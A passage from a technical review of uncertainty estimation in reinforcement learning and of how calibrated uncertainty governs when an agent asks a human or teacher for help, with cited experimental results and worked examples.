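$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \bar b' - b\right)^2 + \left(c + g\right)^2 + \left(\gamma(\bar d' + \bar c' + g') - d\right)^2\right]$$

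A prime marks a value at the next state and action, and a bar marks a slowly updated copy of a network. The ordinary loss adds the three differences (with a minus sign on the middle one) and squares the total. An error in one part can therefore offset an error in another, which is how the prior leaks into the value. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that the ordinary loss is at most three times the separated one. If the networks are flexible enough and the target copies are held fixed, any solution that minimises the separated loss also minimises the ordinary one.

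For example, suppose the robot has turned left at the junction but never climbed the ramp. One member's prior is 3 at the junction and −2 at the foot of the ramp. At the junction, $c$ has learned −3, which cancels the prior. At the foot of the ramp, $c$ happens to be 0.5, which leaves −1.5. If $d$ is still 0 there, training moves $d$ at the junction to $0.9 \times (-1.5) = -1.35$. Another member might have 2 left over at the foot of the ramp, which would give 1.8 at the junction. The members now disagree about turning left because the robot has never tried the ramp, while $b$ learns from the actual reward of −1.

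DEVOTE's uncertainty shows only where data are missing, as do the random value functions of Zanger and colleagues. The corrector's target is $-g$ whatever the reward, so a flexible network can learn it from very few visits. The members' disagreement can therefore disappear after three lucky climbs, even though they all share the base network's inflated value.

### Whether uncertainty tracks the errors

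Diaz-Bone and colleagues first tested their priors on eight standard regression datasets. They sorted each dataset by one input, held out the middle third to test unfamiliar inputs, and held out a tenth of the remaining points to test familiar ones. They repeated this ten times per dataset.

They then selected the unfamiliar points where the model's error was larger than on 90 per cent of the familiar points. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well the model's uncertainty estimates separated these points from the familiar ones. They also measured the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error. The length scale in the table is roughly the distance over which the Fourier prior, a sum of random waves, changes.

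| Method | AUROC, real data | Correlation with error, real data | Correlation with error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Ensemble with standard network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Ensemble with Fourier priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Ensemble with Fourier priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

Fourier priors were best at detecting unfamiliar points, but on the real data the plain ensemble's uncertainty tracked the size of the errors best. This is probably because the plain ensemble's members trained on the labels, while the priors and correctors did not. The uncertainty from the priors and correctors depends only on where the inputs lie, so it can't reflect how hard the function is to fit in a given region. On the artificial data, the Fourier priors had an advantage because the true function came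 from the same family of smooth random functions that they imitate.

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On the power-plant data, the shorter Fourier prior raised the AUROC from the plain ensemble's 0.557 to 0.907, but on the robot-arm data it raised it only from 0.575 to 0.603. On the building-energy data, the plain ensemble did better. The errors on real data are also approximate because the true function is unknown, so Diaz-Bone and colleagues used the predictions of a network trained on the full dataset instead.

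The action-value experiments used two simulated tasks, a cart that swings up a pole and a running cheetah. The researchers froze a partly trained policy and trained only the value networks for two million steps. For each task, they created 120 test states by combining six configurations with 20 values of one velocity. The reference value for each state was the average return from 16 rollouts of up to 2,500 steps, with a discount rate of 0.99, so rewards beyond that length would hardly count. They measured how familiar each test state was by estimating how densely 30,000 visited states surrounded it, then compared the most familiar third with the least familiar third.

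On the cart task, the separated loss improved both the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation between uncertainty and value errors at every length scale tested. Ordinary training gave almost the same uncertainty everywhere and slightly overestimated the values. On the cheetah task, the separated loss improved both measures only at length scales of 2.5 or more. At shorter length scales, ordinary training badly overestimated the values, so the choice of prior still mattered a great deal.

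Diaz-Bone and colleagues call these measures calibration, but neither tests the size of the uncertainty. Both measures would stay the same if every stated standard deviation were ten times smaller, as with agent C in the earlier example. Both methods also made poor predictions for some unfamiliar states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues plot bands of one standard deviation around the predictions and warn that these aren't calibrated intervals, so the reference value may lie outside them.

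The same experiment could have tested calibration. One would take the squared error at each of the 120 states, subtract the sampling noise of the 16 rollouts, and compare the result with the stated variance. (Neighbouring states have similar errors, so 120 states from three training runs are worth fewer than 120 independent tests.)

### Detecting unfamiliar states

A simpler requirement is that the agent be more uncertain in situations unlike its training. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using a small grid world and a modified Lunar Lander. In the grid world, the agent trained with its start in the left room and its goal in the right. Successive test versions moved the start further right and the goal further left, until they had swapped sides. In Lunar Lander, the test versions moved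 the landing pad from the upper left towards the lower right.

Researchers classed a state as unfamiliar if its uncertainty exceeded the average for familiar states by more than one standard deviation. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of unfamiliar states detected. The ensembles had ten outputs on shared hidden layers. The best one, which had a random prior, scored 0.903 on the most altered version of Lunar Lander. Detection generally improved as the environment differed more from the one used in training.

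Even with 80 passes per prediction, Concrete Dropout's uncertainty scores varied widely and had no clear relation to how much the environment had changed. The gap in uncertainty between familiar and altered grids widened over training with the ensemble, but not with dropout.

This threshold adapts to the scale of each method, so this test doesn't check the size of the uncertainty either. If the uncertainties for familiar states are roughly normally distributed, about 16 per cent of those states lie above the threshold. An agent that used this rule to ask for advice would therefore use part of its advice budget on states it already knows.

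Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, got a much worse result for ensembles. They trained DQNs on Cartpole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander and then replaced the states with pure random noise. Ensembles and dropout detected the noise poorly. Two methods that take the distance from the training data into account did very well. One, deep kernel learning, applies a Gaussian process to features from a network. The other, an evidential network, estimates how common a state's features were in training and converts this into an amount of evidence $n$. It then mixes its prediction $\chi$ with a deliberately vague prior:

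$$\chi^{\text{post}} = \frac{n^{\text{prior}}\chi^{\text{prior}} + n\chi}{n^{\text{prior}} + n}$$

If $n^{\text{prior}} = 1$, the network's own prediction has a weight of three quarters in a state where $n = 3$. When the input is random noise, $n$ is close to zero, so nearly all the weight is on the vague prior.

The two studies' findings may be compatible. Sedlmeier and colleagues rearranged a familiar environment, while Charpentier and colleagues used inputs that no real state would produce, and an ensemble that detects a moved landing pad may still fail to detect a broken sensor. The ensembles also differed. Only the earlier study tried prior functions, though its ensembles without them also did well.

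Charpentier and colleagues also tracked uncertainty during training. Only the evidential network's uncertainty fell as the agent gained experience. With the other methods, uncertainty rose or didn't settle, possibly because the values grow during training. In the simple dropout network described earlier, the spread is always 32 per cent of the estimate. If a Cartpole agent improves until its value rises from 20 to 120, the spread rises from 6 to 38, even though the agent has learned the task better.

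Changes in the effect of an action were the hardest to detect. When Charpentier and colleagues added noise to the agent's actions instead of its states, none of the methods was guaranteed to give higher uncertainty estimates. A robot with slipping wheels may be in a familiar corridor, in which case a measure of how familiar the state is won't prompt it to call the operator.

### What agents did with their uncertainty

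Another kind of test measures how well an agent performs when it relies on its uncertainty estimates, without comparing them to reference values. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) used this test on contextual bandits, problems in which the agent receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and gets its reward immediately. There are no later states or bootstrapped targets, so these cannot explain any failure.

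Most of the agents drew one sample from their beliefs and took the action that looked best under it. Riquelme and colleagues ran each method 50 times per problem and ranked the methods by the reward they lost. They tried most methods both with settings that seemed reasonable in advance and with settings tuned on each of two datasets. The table gives the mean ranks. Lower is better, and the worst method came 47th.

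| Method | Untuned | Tuned on mushroom data | Tuned on Statlog data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that always takes the best-looking action | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| The same, with occasional random actions | 23.6 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 20.3 | 26.4 |
| Ensemble | 22.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| Bayesian regression on the network's last layer | 22.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Bayes by Backprop (a learned distribution for every weight) | 39.8 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
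| Linear model with exact uncertainty | 13.9 | 16.8 | 18.1 |

The ensemble barely outperformed taking occasional random actions, and dropout's performance depended heavily on its settings. Both methods helped on some of the real datasets but failed on harder artificial problems that required exploration. The linear model did best in most columns of the results table, although it can't represent curved relationships, which suggests that good uncertainty estimates can make up for cruder predictions.

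The hardest test problem requires a lot of exploration. In each round, the agent sees a random point in a circle of radius 1 and chooses one of five actions. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four yield about 1, except near the edge, where one of them yields about 50, depending on the quadrant. If the outer region starts at a radius of 0.95, it contains fewer than 10 per cent of the points. An overconfident agent can settle on the action that yields 1.2 and never collect the evidence that another action is better near the edge.

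This feedback also limits what a calibration test can reveal. Riquelme and colleagues point out that an agent may repeat one poor action until its beliefs about that action are accurate. Its beliefs about the other actions stay close to the prior, as they should with so little data. Comparing the agent's beliefs with the correct posterior would then show little error, even though the agent had already lost a great deal of reward.

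Understated uncertainty didn't always hurt, however. Riquelme and colleagues tested two simplified versions of a linear model, both of which ignored the correlations between its weights. If two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, one version keeps the standard deviations at 1 and the other reduces them to 0.44. The correct standard deviation for the sum of the two weights is 1.95, and the narrower version gives only 0.62. Yet the narrower version had a mean rank of 15.8, slightly better than the full model's 16.4, while the wider one had a mean rank of 30.6 because it explored too much. An agent that asks for advice faces a similar trade-off, since needless requests use up its budget.

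The results change again in a task with several steps. In *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić (2017) trained Bayesian versions of a DQN to help simulated users find a restaurant in Cambridge. The agent chose among 14 actions per turn for up to 25 turns and learned from 4,000 dialogues. Bayes by Backprop, which did badly on the bandits, was the only network method to match a Gaussian process. Dropout, Concrete Dropout and an ensemble with shared hidden layers learned no faster than a plain DQN with random exploration.

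Tegho and colleagues also trained the agents with errors in 15 per cent of the user's input and tested them with errors in 45 per cent. The Gaussian process had the highest success rate, followed closely by Bayes by Backprop. Of the other methods, only the plain DQN caught up, at the end of training. These results are averages of three runs and measure success rather than calibration. The amount of training may explain the reversal, because Riquelme and colleagues found that variational methods such as Bayes by Backprop needed many more updates between decisions before their uncertainty was usable.

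Zanger and colleagues also tried an ensemble of 15 members in the door-opening task, which averaged 10.50 in the smallest grid and 6.09 in the largest. It did nearly as well as an ensemble of 35 in the smallest grid, but the larger ensemble did somewhat better in the largest.

### Comparison with the classification results

The advantage of ensembles over dropout in classification mostly carries over to action values. Sedlmeier and colleagues note that their result matches earlier work on image classification, where ensembles also gave better calibrated uncertainty. The earlier work suggested that dropout does worse because it leaves a network with less capacity and produces less varied predictions. Prior functions also helped with value learning, as they did in the Neural Testbed.

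Other results conflict from one task to another. Dropout was usually better calibrated than a single network on images, but it didn't help in the dialogue task. Concrete Dropout achieved full coverage in the crash simulations but failed to detect altered grid worlds. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights were disappointing on images and didn't help in the dialogue task, yet they worked well for Sedlmeier and colleagues. On corrupted images, five ensemble members gave most of the benefit, while a much bigger ensemble did better on the largest door-opening grid.

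Some of these results may conflict because the tests measured different things. The image tests compared stated probabilities with the frequency of correct answers. Apart from Nuttall's, the tests on agents measured how well uncertainty ranks states or how much reward the agent earned. They can support using an ensemble rather than dropout to choose which states to ask about, but they can't justify a fixed request threshold such as the 0.11 that Da Silva and colleagues used. To set one, a designer would have to run rollouts from many states in the agent's task, including those it rarely visits.

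## How overconfidence makes an agent skip a request

An agent should ask for help when it expects to lose more by acting alone than by asking. A threshold such as 0.11 is a substitute for that comparison. The expected loss from acting alone depends on the agent's uncertainty estimate, so if that estimate is too low, the agent may skip a worthwhile request.

### The expected loss from acting alone

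Suppose an agent prefers one of two actions, and let $D$ be the true value of the preferred action minus the true value of the other. The agent's belief about $D$ is a normal distribution with mean $m > 0$ and standard deviation $s$. If it acts alone, it loses nothing when $D$ is positive and loses $-D$ when $D$ is negative. Its expected loss is therefore

$$L(m,s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,-D)\right] = s\,\varphi(m/s) - m\,\Phi(-m/s),$$

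where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. A teacher who always knows the better action removes this loss, so the agent should ask whenever $L(m,s)$ exceeds the cost $c$ of a request.

With $m = 1$ and $s = 1$, the expected loss is $0.242 - 0.159 = 0.083$. If the agent estimates the standard deviation as 0.5 instead, it calculates an expected loss of $0.5 \times 0.054 - 0.023 = 0.004$. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, the agent should ask but doesn't. A much smaller error would have the same effect, because the agent skips the request whenever its estimated standard deviation is below about 0.85.

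The damage from overconfidence depends heavily on how far apart the two actions' values seem to be. The table shows the expected loss with the correct standard deviation of 1 and with a stated standard deviation of 0.5.

| Estimated gap | Correct expected loss | Stated expected loss | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.004 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.0000036 | about 2,400 |

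An overconfident agent may still ask for help when two actions look equally good. It is much more likely to skip a request it should make when one action looks clearly better. The expected loss from choosing that action then comes entirely from the tail of the agent's belief, where the other action is actually better, and overconfidence makes the agent underestimate the probability of that tail.

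The robot is in this situation after three lucky climbs. If it states zero uncertainty, it calculates an expected loss of zero. Under the belief worked out earlier for a prior standard deviation of 10, the ramp is worth 5.8, give or take 5.3, compared with 4.58 for the corridor. The expected loss is then about 1.6 points per trip, so the robot should call the operator unless a call takes away more points than that.

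One answer can also help on later visits. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) gives a lower bound on the value of advice in a recurring situation. If advice succeeds with probability $\eta$ and reduces the loss per visit from $g$ to $\epsilon$ for $k$ visits, it is worth at least $\eta k (g - \epsilon)$ before subtracting the cost of asking. With $\eta = 0.9$, $k = 10$, $\epsilon = 0$ and the correct loss $g = 0.083$, the bound is 0.75. The overconfident agent calculates a bound of only 0.038, so it still doesn't ask.

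### Small risks over many steps

A risk that looks negligible at one step can be serious over a whole run. Suppose an agent estimates its risk of failure at 1 per cent per step when the true risk is 5 per cent. Its estimate implies a chance of failing within 50 steps of $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39 per cent, but the true chance is 92 per cent. (The steps needn't be independent, as long as each per-step figure is the risk given that nothing has gone wrong so far.) If the agent asks for help whenever its estimated risk at a step exceeds 2 per cent, it never asks, though it would ask at every step if its estimate were correct.

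*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds a theory on this product of probabilities. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. It never observes the payoffs themselves. The robot can learn that it fell down the stairs, but after a safe trip it can't learn that it had a 3 per cent chance of falling.

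In most learning theory, an agent's average loss per step only has to shrink towards zero. An agent controlling a robot could make 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and still be on course to meet that standard, but a single mistake may be too many if it destroys the robot. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total difference between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe to approach zero as runs get longer.

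Their general result is discouraging. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The result changes under two conditions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and the mentor's advice must carry over to similar situations. With $\mu_t(x,a)$ as the chance that action $a$ is safe in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ as the mentor's policy, the latter condition is

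$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

For example, if $L$ is 0.01 per metre, using advice from two metres away lowers the chance of staying safe by at most 2 percentage points. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total shortfall and rate of asking both approach zero. Losing 2 points at every step would still be too much, because the chance of staying safe for 50 steps could fall to $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent. A long run therefore requires advice from closer situations.

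*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to Markov decision processes in which actions can have permanent effects. The agent's total shortfall and its number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Both guarantees depend on how well advice transfers between similar states. They don't cover an agent that uses a network's predicted variance to decide when to ask, and the impossibility result is a reason not to assume that such an agent can safely become independent.

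### Thresholds on the average variance

The rule that researchers commonly use in practice is much simpler. As described earlier, Da Silva and colleagues have the student ask when its value predictions disagree by more than a fixed threshold. The predictions come from $h$ output heads on one network, and the measure of disagreement is their variance, averaged over the set of actions $A$:

$$u(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \text{Var}\left(Q_1(s,a), \dots, Q_h(s,a)\right)$$

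This formula leaves out the gap between the actions' values, so it can make the agent ask for help in the wrong states. The table compares two invented states with two actions each, independent errors and a threshold of 0.11.

| Estimated values | Variance of each value | Decision | Expected loss from acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 0.20 | Ask | almost 0 |
| 1 and 0.9 | 0.08 | Act alone | 0.11 |

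The average variance can also be low when the agent understands one action poorly and the others well. Suppose the heads agree on three of four actions but give the fourth a variance of 0.4. The average is 0.1, so the agent doesn't ask. If the fourth action looks only 0.1 worse than the best of the others, the expected loss is about 0.21.

The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variances by 100, although the task hasn't changed. The rule reflects the burden of a request only through the choice of threshold.

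Still, the rule worked well in Da Silva and colleagues' experiments. In their grid world, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole. Next to a hole, it had a 25 per cent chance of falling in whatever it did. An agent with five heads learned faster than one without advice or with advice at random times. It did as well as importance advising, in which the teacher steps in when its own values for the best and worst actions differ widely, and it used fewer of its 700 advised steps. In Pong, it beat all three alternatives, also with less advice. (The Pong version used the variance of a single value per state, with no separate estimates for the actions.)

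Both agents stopped asking before the budget ran out. A well-informed agent should do this, but an overconfident one would too. The good scores suggest that stopping did little harm in these two tasks. In the grid world, Da Silva and colleagues also varied the number of heads and found that an agent's uncertainty spiked in new situations when it had only two heads, but declined smoothly when it had 100.

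The same rule did less well on Cartpole in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The agent improved quickly at first, then got worse when advice ran short, and recovered only after episode 500. The paper attributes the poor allocation of the budget to the threshold. With two actions, the five heads produced only three levels of uncertainty after normalisation: 0 if they all agreed, 0.2 if one disagreed, and 0.3 if two did. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 would therefore have no effect.

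### Requests and scores in Nuttall's experiments

Nuttall used an ensemble, dropout and a variance network to estimate uncertainty in Da Silva and colleagues' rule, and compared the agents' learning. Each agent could make up to 2,000 requests to a trained teacher. On Cartpole, where the teacher always achieved the maximum score of 200, the uncertainty threshold for making a request was 0.3. The table gives the average score over 15 runs, followed by the number of requests made so far.

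| Method | Episode 30 | Episode 50 | Episode 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 51 / 1 | 188 / 862 | 199 / 1,653 |
| Dropout | 30 / 2,000 | 184 / 2,000 | 198 / 2,000 |
| Variance network | 165 / 262 | 200 / 312 | 200 / 409 |
| No advice | 49 / 0 | 172 / 0 | 198 / 0 |

At episode 30, the ensemble had asked for advice about once and performed no better than an agent without a teacher. The variance network's much higher score shows that advice could have helped by then. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that low stated uncertainty can lead an agent to miss useful advice. The ensemble's uncertainty was probably low because newly initialised networks all output similar small values, so their outputs agree before they have learned anything. On Acrobot, the ensemble also started asking only after episode 50.

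But the agent using dropout asked for help as often as it could and did even worse. Nuttall applied dropout to a final layer of 256 units, with a rate of 0.8 on Cartpole. In the simple dropout network described earlier, these settings give a standard deviation of one eighth of the estimated value. The variance would exceed 0.3 once the estimate passed 4.4, which happens when the agent expects to keep the pole up for five steps. Dropout's uncertainty did keep rising as the agent improved. The agent's 2,000 requests would cover only ten full-length episodes and may have taught it little about recovering from its own mistakes.

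The number of requests therefore can't show how many the agent missed. To count missed requests, one would have to identify the states in which advice was worth requesting, for instance by restarting the simulator and comparing the teacher's action with the student's. Nuttall didn't label states this way. The scores show whether the requests helped as a whole, and those requests also change what goes into the replay buffer.

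The variance network's success is a little surprising, since it is meant to measure randomness in the environment and Cartpole's dynamics have none. But its output also includes the squared error of its own fit. On a deterministic task with moving targets, that error may be a useful sign that the agent hasn't finished learning. The network's advantage over the ensemble in total score was statistically significant on Cartpole and Acrobot, but not on the other two tasks.

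On those tasks, asking less often did no clear harm. By episode 150 of Mountain Car, the ensemble had made 174 requests and the variance network had used all 2,000, yet their total scores were about the same. On Lunar Lander, the ensemble had made 427 requests by then and dropout had made 2,000, and their total scores were again similar.

### Thresholds that follow the agent's own history

Nuttall's fixed thresholds ranged from 0.05 on Acrobot to 16 on Lunar Lander. To avoid choosing one for every task and method, Nuttall also tested a rule based on rank. The agent compares its current uncertainty $u_t$ with its last $n$ values and asks if

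$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[u_i < u_t\right] > q.$$

The cut-off $q$ starts at 0.75, so at first the agent asks for help when the current state is more uncertain than three quarters of recent ones. The cut-off rises by 0.05 if the latest episode's return is at least the recent average and falls by 0.05 otherwise, so requests become rarer while the agent improves. It stays between 0.5 and 0.999.

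This rule uses only the order of the uncertainties, so it needs discrimination but not calibration. Overconfidence in only some states can destroy discrimination. Suppose the robot's typical error is 1 in the corridors and 5 by the stairwell, but its uncertainty estimates are 1 and 0.5. The stairwell then ranks below the corridors in uncertainty, so the robot doesn't call for help by the stairwell, the one place where it should.

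An uncertainty's rank also doesn't show whether a request is worthwhile. With a rank cut-off of 0.75, an agent with a stable spread of uncertainties asks for help at about a quarter of its steps, however much or little it has learned.

With dropout on Cartpole, the adaptive rule cut requests by a third. Total scores were mostly similar to those with fixed thresholds, except on Lunar Lander, where the ensemble's total fell from 1,992 to 934 and the variance network's rose from 1,967 to 3,227. The Lunar Lander results were very noisy, however. On Cartpole, the variance network needed 536 requests to reach its final score, compared with 1,105 for the ensemble and 2,000 for dropout. The rule removes differences in scale, so they can't explain the different request counts. The methods must also have differed in which states they ranked as most uncertain, or when they ranked them that way.

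Nuttall suggests that calibration may matter less for advising, because on Lunar Lander the variance network had a much worse calibration error than the ensemble but didn't learn any worse. The overall scale of the uncertainty estimates doesn't affect a rule based on rank. With fixed thresholds, tuning can hide a wrong scale by correcting for it through trial and error. Nuttall tried 24 combinations of threshold and method setting for each method on each task and kept the best. A hospital robot can't repeat its first month 24 times to find the right threshold. Without calibration, it also can't weigh its uncertainty against the burden of a call for help.

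Other researchers have adopted similar thresholds. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* adjusts its threshold to recent uncertainties, which come from a second network with dropout that trains on the same targets as the agent. Its methods didn't beat earlier ones that reuse past advice. In *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent's flaws easily distort its own uncertainty estimate. They train a separate network to extract features of each state, compare these features with those of past states, and use a percentile of recent comparisons as the threshold. Their agents learned faster than earlier ones on a range of games, but they also reused advice and earned extra reward for following it, so the improvement may not come from how they chose when to ask.

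*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how long advice should last. Its agents were trained to cross simulated intersections without traffic lights. An agent asked for advice when either its epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty exceeded a percentile of recent values. It then followed an expert for a set number of steps and afterwards had to drive alone for a while. The table gives success rates on unfamiliar intersections, where the agents had no expert. The budget is the share of training steps in which advice was available.

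| Advice during training | Moderately heavy traffic | Heaviest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.670 | 0.553 |
| One step at a time, 50% budget | 0.673 | 0.527 |
| Five steps at a time, 25% budget | 0.694 | 0.577 |
| Five steps at a time, 50% budget | 0.735 | 0.607 |
| Five steps at a time, 75% budget | 0.642 | 0.471 |

Single-step advice made no clear difference. One step of a lane change, for example, teaches little about the whole manoeuvre. The largest advice budget left the agents worse off than no advice. The expected-loss rule for a single action can therefore undervalue a request that starts a useful sequence, and it leaves out the harm of depending on the expert. The results come from three training runs per setting, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.09. Abouelazm and colleagues also didn't compare their agents with ones that received the same amount of advice at random times,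 so the gain may not come from the uncertainty estimates.

### Choosing help as an ordinary action

An agent doesn't need a separate threshold if asking for help is one of its actions and has its own value. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained agents to label handwritten digits. A correct label earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. An eleventh action, which stood for asking for help, always earned 0.25, so the agent should ask when its best label has less than a 25% chance of being right.

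When shown pictures of clothing, a single network that took the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help on less than 2 per cent of them. Such a network skips the help action if even one of its ten predicted rewards for the digit labels is above 0.25.

The more cautious agents used an ensemble of networks. The algorithm repeatedly draws $N$ reward predictions from the ensemble and improves the policy against the $k$ worst. Suppose three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for calling a shoe a "7". The average, 0.4, is higher than the 0.25 for help, but the worst prediction, 0.1, is lower. The networks' predictions for the help action agree even on unfamiliar pictures, because its reward never varied in training.

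With $k = 1$ and $N = 20$, the agent asked for help on 29 per cent of the clothing pictures when it needed one policy for the whole collection. When it planned for each picture separately, it asked on 89 per cent, because the worst case could then differ from picture to picture. It asked on 68 per cent of the pictures of letters, and many of the letters it labelled without help looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". It asked on at most 2 per cent of ordinary digits.

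Planning for the worst cases partly makes up for an ensemble that disagrees too little, but it doesn't correct the ensemble and still depends on some disagreement. If all the networks had predicted 0.9 for the shoe, even the most cautious policy would have labeled it a "7". The task also had no later states, so the networks learned from actual rewards rather than bootstrapped targets.

### When the advice is unreliable

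So far the teacher has usually known what to do. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the helper in FrozenLake, a grid with holes that end the run. At each step they ran a trained policy network 100 times with dropout, and the agent asked for help when the network's total uncertainty exceeded a fixed threshold. They call precise calibration "less critical" here because the uncertainty only triggers a request. But they chose the thresholds through an automated search, and the right threshold depended on the helper. Several mid-sized language models needed thresholds above 0.9 to keep out their bad advice.

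On new maps of the size used in training, help brought no consistent gain. On the largest maps, the policy scored 0.79 alone and no higher with any helper, and one helper lowered the score to 0.71. When Monteiro and colleagues moved a policy from 8 × 8 maps to 4 × 4 maps, it scored zero alone, 0.95 with either of the two largest language models, and below 0.1 with four of the five smaller ones. The agent asked for help at every step in this test. Its uncertainty was rightly high, but a rule of always asking would have produced the same result.

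Shihab and colleagues come closest to the expected-loss rule in a working agent. They point out that an unfamiliar state may not need advice if every plausible set of values favours the same action, while a small uncertainty in a familiar state can change the decision. Their agent predicts which answers the helper might give, what it would do after each one, and how much better that would be than acting alone. If $\hat\Delta$ is the average predicted benefit and $\beta$ is a margin for error, the agent asks when

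$$\hat\Delta - \beta \ge c.$$

The table shows the results in a small grid world where the agent had to reach an object, with a small language model as the helper. The figures are averages over 20 runs of 60 episodes.

| Rule | Return | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| Ask when uncertainty is high | 0.087 | 557 |
| Ask when the predicted benefit exceeds the cost | 0.117 | 139 |
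| The same, with a margin for error | 0.122 | 75 |

The helper's advice was often poor, so always asking did worse than never asking. Under the uncertainty rule, uncertainty exceeded the threshold in almost every state, and the agent also did slightly worse than if it had never asked. The benefit rule did better, though perhaps only because it asked less often. When the number of requests was held equal, the benefit rule clearly beat random timing in one of four comparisons and never clearly beat making all the requests at the start. On another task, the benefit rule did no better than never asking.

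The margin for error was itself overconfident when advice seemed useful. Shihab and colleagues wanted it to cover the true error 90 per cent of the time, but it did so in only 47 per cent of those cases. Fitting the margin separately for those cases raised coverage to 85 per cent. A margin of 2.14 satisfied their theorem, but it was so large that the agent never asked for advice.

That last result points to a problem with subtracting the margin from the estimated benefit. Doing so protects the agent from asking for useless advice, but it also makes the agent ask less often when it is less sure of the benefit. Even when the margin is valid, the agent can skip requests whose benefit exceeds the penalty for asking by up to $2\beta$. This is reasonable if a missed request loses a few points. Near an open stairwell, where a missed request could lead to a fall, it would make more sense to add the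 margin and ask whenever the benefit might plausibly exceed the penalty.

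## Correcting miscalibrated value estimates

If an agent's uncertainty estimates are consistently half as large as they should be, doubling them corrects the error. Recalibration generalizes this idea by fitting a correction to held-out data without changing the network. Temperature scaling does this for classifiers, and similar methods exist for numerical forecasts, learned models of the environment and action values.

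### Recalibrating a numerical forecast

The method of Kuleshov and colleagues starts by finding where each held-out outcome $y_t$ falls in its predicted distribution. $F_t(y_t)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an overconfident one, they pile up at both ends. The correction $R$ replaces each stated level $p$ with the share of outcomes actually observed below it:

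$$R(p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[F_t(y_t) \le p\right]$$

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the predicted 95 per cent quantile, then $R(0.95) = 0.8$. The predicted value becomes the 80 per cent quantile, and the new 95 per cent quantile is higher. Kuleshov and colleagues fit $R$ by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function closest to the data.

They tested this on eight regression datasets. For networks with dropout, the correction reduced the calibration error on every dataset, from between 0.043 and 0.205 to between 0.015 and 0.065. For a Bayesian linear model, the error rose slightly on two of the eight. They recommend fitting $R$ to separate calibration data, but in these experiments they fitted it to the training data and saw no significant overfitting. That is risky for a large network, because if it has memorised its training data, its errors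 there are tiny and $R$ would make it more confident.

For an action value, fitting $R$ to single returns produces intervals for single returns. To correct a belief about the average return instead, one can use the earlier trick with two independent returns $G_i$ and $G_i'$ from the same state and action. A single scaling factor $c$ for the stated standard deviations $\sigma_i$ is then

$$c^2 = \frac{\sum_i (G_i - \mu_i)(G_i' - \mu_i)}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

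If the products average 1 and the stated variances average 0.25, every standard deviation should double.

### Recalibrated models of the environment

Malik and colleagues applied the regression method to agents that plan with a learned model. In each round, the agent collects new transitions and splits all its data into a training set and a calibration set. It trains the model on the first, fits the correction on the second, and plans with the corrected model. Because the agent refits the correction every round, the correction can adjust to the new states the agent reaches.

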